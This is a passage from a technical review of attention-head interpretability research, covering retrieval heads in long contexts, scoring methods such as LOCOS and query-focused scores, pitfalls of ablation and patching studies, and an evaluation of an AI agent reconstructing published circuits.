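The following design is illustrative, and nobody has reported results from it. It uses invented phrases, as the acronym study did, so that the model can't rely on memorized ones. The labels don't match the phrases' initials, so the model has to use the definitions. A prompt might read: "The river copper window (KLD) opened in May. The garden metal parcel (MTF) closed in June. The full name of the KLD is the". The next token should be "river".

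Three altered prompts change one thing each:

| Prompt | Definitions | Label in the question | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | river copper window (KLD), garden metal parcel (MTF) | KLD | river |
| Different question | The same | MTF | garden |
| Switched labels | river copper window (MTF), garden metal parcel (KLD) | KLD | garden |
| Undefined label | The same as the original | PSB | Neither |

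The labels should have the same number of tokens, so that every position corresponds across prompts. The measure is the logit of "river" minus the logit of "garden". Suppose this difference is 3 in the original and −3 with switched labels. If patching one head's output from the switched run into the original lowers the difference to 1, the head accounts for a third of the total change. Patching a head that only carries the label from the question should change the difference when the question is switched but not when the definitions are, because the question then still contains "KLD". Patching a head that retrieves the linked phrase should change the difference in both cases.

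The order of the definitions should vary so that a head could not succeed by always selecting the first one. Half of the prompts should put the label before the phrase to test the prediction about pointers.

Real abbreviations usually share letters with their phrases, so a second set of prompts should use "RCW" for "river copper window". A third set should mention the phrase without a label and introduce "RCW" only in the question. The model then has no definition to use, so any heads that help it choose "river" must be using the initials.

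If the model isn't relying on memory, it should be no more likely to write "river" than "garden" when the definitions are removed. A false definition of a familiar abbreviation, such as "amber tin cabinet (ATC)", would then make the text support "amber" while memory of "air traffic control" supports "air". Disabling heads that read the definition should lower the logit of "amber" but not that of "air".

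Once the model has written the first word of "river copper window", a token induction head can find the earlier "river" and supply "copper" and then "window". Writing the first word correctly therefore doesn't show that any head retrieved the whole phrase. A better test would add a second phrase with the same first word, such as "river metal parcel". The researcher would patch a head just before the model writes "river" and measure the logit of "copper" minus that of "metal" one token later. Feucht and colleagues used the same delay to find concept induction heads. A head that supplied only "river" should have no effect on this difference.

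Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers would show how much damage to expect from any ablation of that size. With the heads under study disabled, the model should still be able to repeat phrases that have no abbreviation, a check suggested by Elhelo and Geva's control tasks. If it can't, those heads are probably involved in copying generally rather than specifically in linking abbreviations to phrases.

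To find out where the model stores the link, a researcher could use He and colleagues' method for names to block attention from "KLD" to the phrase inside the definition. If the model then chooses between the two phrases at random, information about the phrase must normally pass to "KLD" in the definition. If the model still answers correctly, the link must reach the question by another route, such as the closing bracket or a tag that the phrase received before the label appeared.

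## Retrieving phrases from long contexts

A model may have to write "air traffic control" 30,000 tokens after the definition of "ATC". At that distance, a head has to pick out a few tokens from tens of thousands. Much of the research on this problem builds on *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a small group of attention heads it calls retrieval heads.

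### The planted-sentence test

Wu and colleagues used the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must answer a question using a short sentence planted in a long, unrelated text. One planted sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. The team checked that the model could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the planted sentence.

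As the model writes its answer, the researchers find the position that gets each head's largest attention weight. A head earns credit for a token if this position is inside the planted sentence and holds the same token that the model is writing. The retrieval score is then:

Retrieval score = tokens for which the head earns credit / all tokens in the planted text

Suppose the planted text is "a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word. An invented head might attend as follows:

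| Token the model writes | Token with the largest weight | Position | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | "a" | Elsewhere in the text | No |
| "sandwich" | "sandwich" | Planted text | Yes |
| "in" | "Dolores" | Planted text | No |
| "Dolores" | "Dolores" | Planted text | Yes |
| "Park" | "Park" | Planted text | Yes |

The head gets credit for three of the five tokens, so its score is 0.6. Only the largest attention weight counts, so a head that gave 0.45 of its attention to the right token and 0.55 to the start token would get no credit.

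Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, with three planted sentences, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text. They count a head as a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1.

A token induction head can receive the same credit because it attends to the earlier "Park" once the model has written "Dolores". Wu and colleagues consider retrieval heads a different type because these heads select information according to the context, but the score doesn't measure whether they do.

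### How many heads qualify

In the paper's detailed results, about 3 to 6 per cent of heads were retrieval heads, although the abstract gives the figure as under 5 per cent. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero. The proportions were similar in all the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models tested.

Training a model further, either on long texts or for use as a chatbot, left the heads' scores largely unchanged, with correlations above 0.8 between the original and later versions. The heads therefore exist before a model learns to handle very long texts.

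Retrieval heads also differ in how much of a sentence they cover. Some received credit for the whole planted sentence, others only for parts such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on texts of up to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads received credit for at least one token in every test. The model may therefore rely on several heads to copy one long phrase.

### Masking retrieval heads and random heads

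Wu and colleagues then masked (disabled) the top retrieval heads and tested the models on new planted sentences. With 50 heads masked, about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 on the test. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

As the team masked more heads, the models first left out parts of the answer, such as Dolores Park, and later gave fluent but wrong answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The partial answers fit the finding that different heads cover different parts of the sentence, because the remaining heads could still supply some of it.

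The effect was smaller on a more realistic task, in which Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads reduced its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2 and 23.1 per cent in the two reported results. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that this group of heads helps models copy from long texts. Masking these heads had little effect when the model answered general questions directly from memory, so the damage is fairly specific.

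### When the answer uses different words

If a passage mentions Paris and the question asks for the country, a head might attend to "Paris" and raise the logit of "France". Because the two tokens don't match, the head would get no credit, even if it supplied the whole answer.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) compared retrieval scores on the standard planted-sentence test and on NoLiMa. In NoLiMa, a version of the same test, the question and the relevant passage need not share any words, so the model has to use the passage's meaning. The highest average retrieval score was 0.97 on the standard test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

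The score can also miss heads that retrieve a phrase in its original words. When the model is about to write "Dolores Park", a concept induction head should attend to "Park", where the meaning of the name is complete. But the model writes "Dolores" next, so the score does not count the head's attention to "Park" as retrieval. The retrieval score is therefore best at finding heads that copy a phrase one token at a time.

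### Attention from the question to the passage

One alternative is to measure where a head attends while the model reads the question, before it writes any of the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score a head by how much attention it gives to the relevant passage:

Query-focused score(*h*) = (1/|*q*|) Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*(*i*, *j*)

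Here *q* is the question, |*q*| is its number of tokens, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is the head's attention from question token *i* to passage token *j*. If three question tokens give the passage 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 of their attention, the score is 0.4. The researchers average this score over many questions. They need to know which passage is relevant but not the answer, so the answer's wording doesn't affect the score.

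They scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 70 questions about long conversations with a chat assistant. Of the top 32 heads, only 8 were also among the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the planted-sentence test almost completely, while masking the original retrieval heads hurt its performance much less. This is surprising because the original retrieval heads were chosen using that same test.

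The result was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. Masking 16 query-focused heads did more damage than masking 16 original retrieval heads, but the gap was smaller with 32 of each.

The researchers also used the heads to search long texts, ranking passages by the attention they received from 16 heads. The table shows how many of the relevant passages Llama-3.1-8B found in long conversations:

| Heads used | Data for choosing them | Relevant passages found |
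|---|---|---|
| Random heads | None | 59.8% |
| All heads | None | 73.2% |
| Original retrieval heads | Planted sentences | 81.5% |
| Query-focused heads | Planted sentences | 83.4% |
| Query-focused heads | Long conversations | 85.6% |

Changing the score while keeping the same kind of data raised the result by 1.9 points, and using more natural data added another 2.2.

The masking results make sense if a model has to find the passage before it can copy from it. A head that attends to the passage during the question could pass information about it to later heads. But the score measures only attention, so it doesn't show what these heads output, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism. The score also measures attention to a whole passage, which may contain many phrases besides the one the model needs.

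### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) to measure how much a head raises the logit of the correct answer. For each earlier position *j*, they calculate:

φⱼ = *a*ⱼ (*u* · W_O *v*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the attention weight on position *j*, W_O *v*ⱼ is what the head would write from that position with a weight of 1, and *u* is the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix. The result is how much the head directly adds to that token's logit from position *j*.

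In the paper's illustration, the answer is the name "Yuki", and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The other has a weight of 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit. A measure of attention would score the first head higher, while LOCOS scores the second higher.

A head might also raise the logit of "Yuki" wherever it attends, without retrieving anything. LOCOS therefore compares the planted sentence with an average stretch of the same length from the rest of the text:

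1. Add up φⱼ over the planted sentence. In the paper's worked example, which uses invented numbers, its 12 tokens contribute 4.7 points.
2. Add up φⱼ over the other 2,988 tokens, which contribute 58.3 points.
3. Scale the second total to 12 tokens: 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23.
4. Subtract: 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

The final score is the average over all correctly generated answer tokens. The scaling matters a lot because the rest of the text contributes far more in total than the planted sentence.

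### Disabling the LOCOS heads

Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing each head's query with its average over 50 sample texts. The head still produces an output, but the query that guides its attention no longer depends on the input text.

They tested the effect on 800 new NoLiMa questions. The measure was ROUGE-L, which compares the longest sequence of words shared by the model's answer and the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact. The table shows its score with 50 of its 1,152 heads disabled:

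| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Original retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Original retrieval score on the standard test | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of φⱼ | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 for every group size tested, while disabling five LOCOS heads reduced it to 0.321.

The third row shows that much of the improvement doesn't depend on the heads' output. Choosing heads by their attention to the planted sentence, without requiring a token match, finds heads that matter far more than those with high retrieval scores. Including the heads' output made the method more effective in Qwen3-8B, but not in every model. The two versions did about equally well in two of the six models. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone worked better. Disabling 20 heads chosen this way reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared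 with 0.369 for 20 LOCOS heads.

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them might hurt performance even if they don't retrieve anything. To check this, the team disabled the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which it describes as raising the answer's logit mainly by attending to text outside the planted sentence. Performance stayed near normal. But a head can also have a negative score because it *lowers* the answer's logit when it attends to the planted sentence, and disabling such a head should not hurt performance. Testing the two kinds of head separately would make the check more convincing.

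In stronger controls, models with the LOCOS heads disabled could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts such as which country Paris is in. The heads also mattered in tasks not used to choose them. In Qwen3-8B, disabling them reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a long story.

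Disabling the LOCOS heads also impaired literal copying in five of the six models, though less severely than it impaired reworded answers, so these heads are not specific to rewording. On MuSiQue, the heads with high original retrieval scores mattered more than the LOCOS heads in three models. The two methods therefore seem to find partly different heads, and some tasks may need both sets.

The evidence applies to the LOCOS heads as a group. When the team ranked individual heads in Qwen3-8B by activation patching, only two of the top ten were also in the LOCOS top ten.

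LOCOS also scores each answer token separately. Most NoLiMa answers are two to five tokens long, but the score doesn't show whether a head that helps with the start of a name has also retrieved the rest. Feucht and colleagues' test for concept induction heads measures the effect one token later, and could help answer this.

### How a head chooses between earlier occurrences

The same word may appear dozens of times in a long text, and the model has to use the right occurrence. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Mark Oskin, November 2026) examines this choice in ordinary prose. Oskin measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from four novels.

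To see whether longer matches attract more attention, he compared positions that follow a repeat of the model's most recent tokens. After "w" and "ax", for example, the "wing" in an earlier "waxwing" follows a two-token match, and the "ation" in "relaxation" only a one-token match. Oskin divided the attention on each such position by the head's average attention at the same distance:

| Length of the match | Attention relative to average |
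|---|---|
| One token | 1.71 |
| Two tokens | 3.80 |
| Three or more tokens | 4.6 |

If a head normally gives 0.010 of its attention to a position at that distance, it would give about 0.017 after a one-token match and 0.038 after a two-token match. A third matching token adds much less.

The effect is much larger in some heads. In head 18.0, the figure rose from about 21 for a one-token match to 176 for a two-token match.

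Yet the longest match often does not explain which occurrence the model uses. The 16 copying heads discussed earlier, which Oskin calls "reader heads", were sometimes right when a rule that always picks the longest match was wrong. In about 80 per cent of those cases, they chose an occurrence that shared no preceding token with the current position.

In one example, the model has to continue "said the", and the heads use "said my convict to the sergeant" from hundreds of tokens earlier. The words before "the" are different, but the passage mentions the right person. Heads attend more to a longer match when there is one, but they can also choose a passage by its content when there isn't.

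The 80 per cent figure may not be unusually high, because the rule always takes the longest match, so any occurrence it rejects is likely to have a short match. Oskin did not check this by measuring how often rejected occurrences in general share no preceding token.

He also did not ablate any heads, and he says he identified them by their behaviour. The results show that the heads' attention helps predict what the model will write, but not that the heads cause the model to write it.

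### Finding a word and finding a description

The reader heads' choices were typically about 70 to 130 tokens back, so Oskin ran separate tests at much greater distances. He planted a seven-digit code next to a word, added three similar codes as decoys, and asked the model for the right one. Some questions used the word itself, while others only described it, for example by calling a cat "the pet".

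| Model | Distance in tokens | Correct when the question used the word | Correct when it used a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 72 of 81 | 6 of 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,000 | 77 of 82 | 0 of 82 |

At a distance of 1,000 tokens, both models correctly answered at least 95 per cent of the questions that used descriptions. The models could therefore interpret the descriptions but could not use them to find distant text.

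Asking Mistral-7B to name the described thing first raised its score at 32,000 tokens from 9 to 56 correct answers out of 81. Once the model had written the word, it could search for an exact match.

The LOCOS results may not extend to much longer texts. Gema and colleagues used texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and at those lengths Mistral-7B could still answer most questions that used a description. It is still unknown whether the LOCOS heads can find reworded information across 100,000 tokens. Oskin's results suggest that this would be difficult, although he tested different models.

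### Strengthening attention while the model writes

If query-focused heads find the right passage, increasing the model's attention to that passage should improve its answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DYSCO* with a method that changes attention during generation without further training.

In the first task, the model follows a path through a list of connections, such as "A leads to B". As the list grew longer, the query-focused heads in Qwen3-8B usually still ranked the right connection among the top 5 per cent, but the attention it received fell sharply, and so did the model's accuracy. The heads seemed to find the right information but give it too little weight.

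For each new token, DySCO does the following:

1. It runs the model up to its middle layers and averages the attention of the query-focused heads.
2. It selects the tokens that together receive 95 or 97.5 per cent of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the whole model with log β added to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, where β is greater than 1.

Adding log β to a token's attention score before the softmax multiplies the token's weight by β, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to one. If β is 2 and the selected tokens have 0.10 of a head's attention, their share rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or about 0.18.

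On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER, a test of checking claims about whole books. It also raised the score by 3.5 points on MRCR, where the model must retrieve one conversation from many similar ones. Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to choose DySCO's settings, so the other two results are better evidence that it works on new tasks.

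They also tested versions with random heads, and with a fixed set of tokens selected at the start:

| Method | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Following a path, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 43.4 | 19 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 |
| DySCO with a fixed set of tokens | 47.5 | 23 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 |

Randomly chosen heads produced almost half of the improvement on LongBench v2, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the right heads. On the path task, they made almost no difference. That task requires a different piece of information at each step, which also explains why a fixed set of tokens helped little. At 32,000 tokens, even the full method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 1 to 2 per cent.

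DySCO makes generation about 1.7 times slower. The experiment shows that the query-focused heads select useful tokens, but it does not show which heads then retrieve the answer, because DySCO strengthens attention in every head.

In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the query-focused heads are in layers 17 to 20, while the highest LOCOS scores are in layers 29 to 34. In the base version of the same model, He and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the last position read names mainly around layer 20 and again near the final layer. The middle layers may therefore find the passage, and the late layers may use it to predict the next token.

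LOCOS somewhat favours late layers because it measures only what a head adds directly to the logits. However, the most important heads under activation patching were also in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B. A more direct test would be to disable the query-focused heads and check whether the LOCOS heads still attend to the right passage.

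## How far the causal tests support the claims

Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads reduced Qwen3-8B's score on reworded questions to zero. The model evidently depends on these heads' output, but the result doesn't show that they retrieve a phrase. They could instead direct other heads to the right passage or keep the model on task.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks the evidence for what a head does, from correlation to an account of the mechanism. The table applies this ranking to a head that might retrieve "waxwing".

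| Kind of evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The head attends to "wing" when "waxwing" is due | The head could read the word there |
| Decodable output | The head's output can be converted into "waxwing" | The information is present |
| Effect of an intervention | Ablating the head makes "waxwing" less likely | The head affects the prediction |
| Specific effect | Ablating it harms other tasks much less | The effect is more than general damage |
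| Account of the computation | Changing the word the head reads changes the word it promotes, and its query and key explain why it reads there | The head retrieves the word |

Information can be decodable without causing the behaviour it seems to explain. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives an example from indirect object identification, a task where the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models tend to prefer the repeated name, "John".

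At one such checkpoint of Pythia-160M, the vector at the second "John" contained a direction that indicated whether the name had appeared before. Removing this information lowered the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name from 31.7 to 29.0 per cent. Subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0 per cent, while random directions had almost no effect. If the information had caused the error, removing it should have raised the share.

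### Necessary, sufficient, direct and indirect

Many heads are neither necessary for a behaviour nor sufficient to restore it, but still matter.

Dahiya and Blondin tested necessity and sufficiency in heads that lower the logit of the repeated name in fully trained models. To test necessity, they replaced one head's output in the trained model with that head's average output. To test sufficiency, they copied the trained head's weights into the early checkpoint and left the rest of that model unchanged. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

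| Model | Trained model: fall in logit difference | Trained model: accuracy without the head | Early model: logit difference before and after the transplant | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2.66 | 78% | −0.75, 0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 1.76 | 90% | −0.70, 1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.59 | 99% | −0.54, 0.98 | 41% |

The trained models still usually chose the right name without the head, and the transplant only partly repaired the early models. The head therefore contributes a lot to the preference for "Mary" but is not solely responsible for it. The sufficiency test also depends on the other heads in the early model, just as the eight acronym heads depended on the average outputs of the other 136.

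A head can affect a prediction directly, by adding to the logits, or indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs do. A previous-token head helps the model copy "waxwing" almost entirely through indirect effects, so a measure of direct effects, such as LOCOS, could give it a score near zero even if copying failed without it. The concept copying score measures only indirect effects.

### When other heads compensate

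Removing a head can also change what the remaining heads do. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. They found "name mover heads" that copy the indirect object's name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, "backup name mover heads" that normally contribute little to the copying took over.

Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the backup heads add 0.2. If the backup heads add 2.4 points after a researcher ablates the name mover, the difference falls by only 0.8. From the ablation alone, the researcher would greatly underestimate the name mover's normal contribution.

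A head can compensate for the removal of another head even if it doesn't mainly serve as a backup. McDougall and colleagues described heads that lower the logits of tokens that earlier heads have promoted. If a researcher removes an earlier head that promotes the correct token, a suppressing head lowers that token's logit by less, which partly offsets the effect of the removal.

A model can also perform well after an ablation without compensation, because other heads were already doing the same work. This may be why Pythia-160M still preferred the right name 78 per cent of the time in the experiment above. Compensation changes the remaining heads' contributions, so a researcher can distinguish the two cases by comparing each head's contribution before and after the ablation.

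### An audit of head removal in GPT-2 Small

Huang tested how much the result of an ablation depends on how a researcher performs it. The audit began with an error in existing code.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. To remove one head, a researcher has to set its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. The faulty code set 64 of the 768 resulting numbers to zero.

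A small example with two heads shows the difference. Suppose that head A produces 3, head B produces 1, and the output matrix returns their sum and their difference:

| Intervention | Sum | Difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Remove head A before mixing | 1 | −1 |
| Set the first output to zero after mixing | 0 | 2 |

The test in the last row removes only part of each head's output, so it doesn't show what the model would do without head A.

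Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Every word is a single token. Huang used 100 prompts to select heads and another 100 to test them.

Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. A study that used the faulty method could therefore report a clear ranking of heads that was almost unrelated to their actual effects.

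#### What accuracy hides

GPT-2 Small completed 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts correctly, but solved none of the addition problems that Huang used to check whether the heads matter only for copying. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it would not show any damage to addition. Nor would it show damage to copying that left the correct word ranked first.

Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, in nats. The average on the copying task was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44 per cent. A fall of 0.412 nats would reduce the probability to about 29 per cent, but the correct word could still rank first.

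#### Comparison with other heads

Huang selected the five heads whose removal did the most damage on the first 100 prompts, then measured their effects on the other 100. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. For the controls, the last column gives the range containing the middle 90 per cent of the sets.

| Heads | Average fall when one head is removed | Range |
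|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| From the same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set of either kind matched the selected heads, so the *p*-value was 0.001 for both comparisons, the lowest possible with 1,000 sets. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. This is strong evidence that removing these five heads does unusual damage to copying.

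The evidence that the damage is specific to copying is much weaker. The fall on copying was 0.139 nats larger than the fall on addition, so removing the heads must have reduced the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.273 nats. That is about two thirds of the fall on copying, even though addition doesn't involve copying an earlier word. Removing random sets of heads fairly often produced a gap between the two tasks at least as large as 0.139 nats (*p* = 0.078).

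Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the *p*-value rose to 0.274. Intervening on the selected heads still impaired copying more than intervening on the controls, but there was no good evidence that the selected heads mattered more for copying than for addition.

One possible reason is that four of the five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) are in the first two layers, where damage can affect almost everything the model does later. The list doesn't include 5.1 or 5.5, the induction heads that Kissane and colleagues studied in the same model. GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and Huang removed one head at a time, so the others may have compensated for each removal. A ranking like this can therefore put generally useful heads above the ones that do the copying.

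In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the faulty and correct methods again disagreed, but the effect of the selected heads was specific to copying (*p* = 0.001). The failure in GPT-2 Small is therefore limited to one model and one pair of tasks. Addition is also an odd comparison, because neither model could do it. A task the models perform well would show more clearly whether removing the heads causes general damage.

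Huang set the heads' outputs to zero, which may disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the information the heads carry. Mean or resample ablation would help check this.

### Testing whether the head copies what it reads

Activation patching can disrupt a model too. In one experiment on the early Pythia-160M checkpoint, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the vector at the second "John" with one from a prompt that had a different name there. The logit difference rose by 0.953. Random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the increase came from disrupting the original vector, not from the new name.

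The researchers also tested whether particular heads were copying "John". They selected sets of 12 to 22 heads in four early models and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts that did not repeat a name. This increased the preference for "Mary" over "John" by 0.18 to 0.80 points, so the heads had been contributing to the error.

But a head could raise the logit of "John" without copying it. It could respond to the fact that a name has appeared twice, for example. The source-identity test separates these possibilities:

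1. The researchers run a matching prompt that has another name, such as "Tom", in place of the first "John".
2. They save the selected heads' value vectors at that position.
3. They run the original prompt and replace only those value vectors at the first "John". The text and the second "John" stay the same.
4. They check whether the model's preference moves from "John" towards "Tom".

It did so in all four models:

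| Early model | Heads | Change in the original name's logit | Change in the substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia-160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

This test is better evidence of copying than an ablation because it checks a more precise prediction. Many kinds of damage could lower the logit of "John", but we have no reason to expect general damage to raise the logit of "Tom" in particular. A signal that a name should come next can't explain the result either, since it would be the same for both names.

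The researchers also compared the selected heads with 200 sets of heads from the same layers, matched on six properties, including how much attention the heads gave to each name and how strongly they wrote. In the official Pythia-160M, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092 points, while replacing a matched set improved it by at most 0.056. In the separately trained model, replacing the selected heads improved it by 0.319 points, but replacing a matched set improved it by up to 0.316.

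The source-identity test shows that each *set* of heads copies a name, but individual heads may have different roles. The test also covers only single-token names at early stages of training. The models also preferred the repeated name early in training when names had two tokens, but the researchers did not repeat the test with those names.

Even for these heads, the result may not hold later in training. Replacing them at later checkpoints had a smaller and less consistent effect, and in the official Pythia-160M they eventually became helpful.

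### A head can have several jobs

A head that copies a phrase in one test may do something unrelated elsewhere. Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear example in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. When the team looked at the head across ordinary texts, they found three kinds of attention:

- **Lines:** it attends from one line break to the previous one.
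- **Words:** it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- **Years:** it attends from "776" to "1" in "1776".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three cases. This makes it less likely that the three cases are one job, although the team treats the clusters only as a hint. Nobody has yet tried a stronger test, which would be to split the head into three, one for each job, and check that together they reproduce the original.

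The head's attention between the pieces of a word is its most relevant behavior for research on phrases. This attention might help assemble the word's meaning, but the study doesn't test that. If ablating the head made the model worse on long words, it would still be wrong to call it a "word head", because the same ablation could affect how the model handles line breaks and years.

Even when a head's job seems obvious, it can have unexpected limits. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but when the team tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This cutoff had not been apparent from the head's attention patterns or the features behind them.

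Other heads also have more than one known role. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) defines a type of head by its ability to turn items such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", but reports that these heads also do other tasks. In GPT-2 Small, head 9.9 is a letter mover in the acronym circuit and a name mover in indirect object identification. Both roles involve copying something to the end of the text, so they may be two uses of the same ability.

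### When researchers disagree about a label

A head can behave less consistently than a label such as "previous-token head" suggests. An earlier study gave that label to head 2.6 in Pythia-160M. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

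The label may still be right for the task in the original study. A head could attend to the previous token when the text contains two names and do something else in most other texts. But a label based on one task is a poor predictor of what the head will do in another.

Labels can also depend on how researchers measure and rank the heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated part of the work on GPT-2 Small. The original study had identified heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 as detecting repeated tokens. In the new measurements, head 0.5 scored highest, and the team used it in place of 0.10. They gave each head a single label, but point out that head 10.7, which they label as working against name copying, also has a high induction score.

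These disagreements matter less when a study reports a head's score and the texts it used, because other researchers can then check whether the label fits their own case. They are a bigger problem when a later study treats the label as a fact about the head.

### Different prompts, different circuits

The same head may also perform the same function in different prompts because of different earlier components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing why a head attends to a particular token in a single prompt. The method splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, then removes the most important contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. It adds the removed contributions to the circuit. Repeating this for each earlier head gives a circuit for that prompt alone.

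The team traced indirect object identification in prompts that used 15 wordings and could put either name first. The circuits in GPT-2 Small formed two clear groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M formed smaller groups according to the wording.

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small copied the right name in both orders, but the information that guided its attention was different:

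| Order | Example | Information that guides head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right name second | "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" | "Kelly" is the second item in a pair |
| Right name first | "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" | More general cues about parallel or repeated structure |

Averaging over both kinds of prompt could make this look like one mechanism. Patching from one order into the other could also fail, even though head 9.9 copies a name in both.

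The descriptions in the last column are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote them, and a second one judged whether they fitted new examples. By the team's statistical criterion, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable. The method explains why a head attends to a token, but does not show that the model needs that attention for its answer. In a separate check, removing some of the signals often affected performance on the task.

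All 800 prompts in the acronym study had the same layout, so the circuit's eight heads may get their information in other ways when the phrase is longer or the acronym comes several sentences later. Finding the same letter movers in a new layout would not rule this out, because something different could be guiding them.

### Published circuits as answer keys

To check interpretability experiments carried out by language models, Haklay and colleagues used six published circuits, including the acronym circuit, as answer keys. They told a research agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 which heads and MLPs belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what those components did. The agent could look at attention patterns, decode outputs and design its own patching experiments. It then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched its descriptions with the published ones.

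The agent's results were often close to the published accounts but rarely matched them completely. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments, did about as well.

However, agreement with a published circuit is hard to interpret. The published account may be incomplete or wrong, as the dispute over head 2.6 suggests. Claude could also list the heads in the indirect object identification circuit, and their roles, without running any experiments. For a less familiar circuit, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

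To test how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed random noise into its experimental results. The agent's performance fell substantially once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain its performance. With less noise, performance hardly changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

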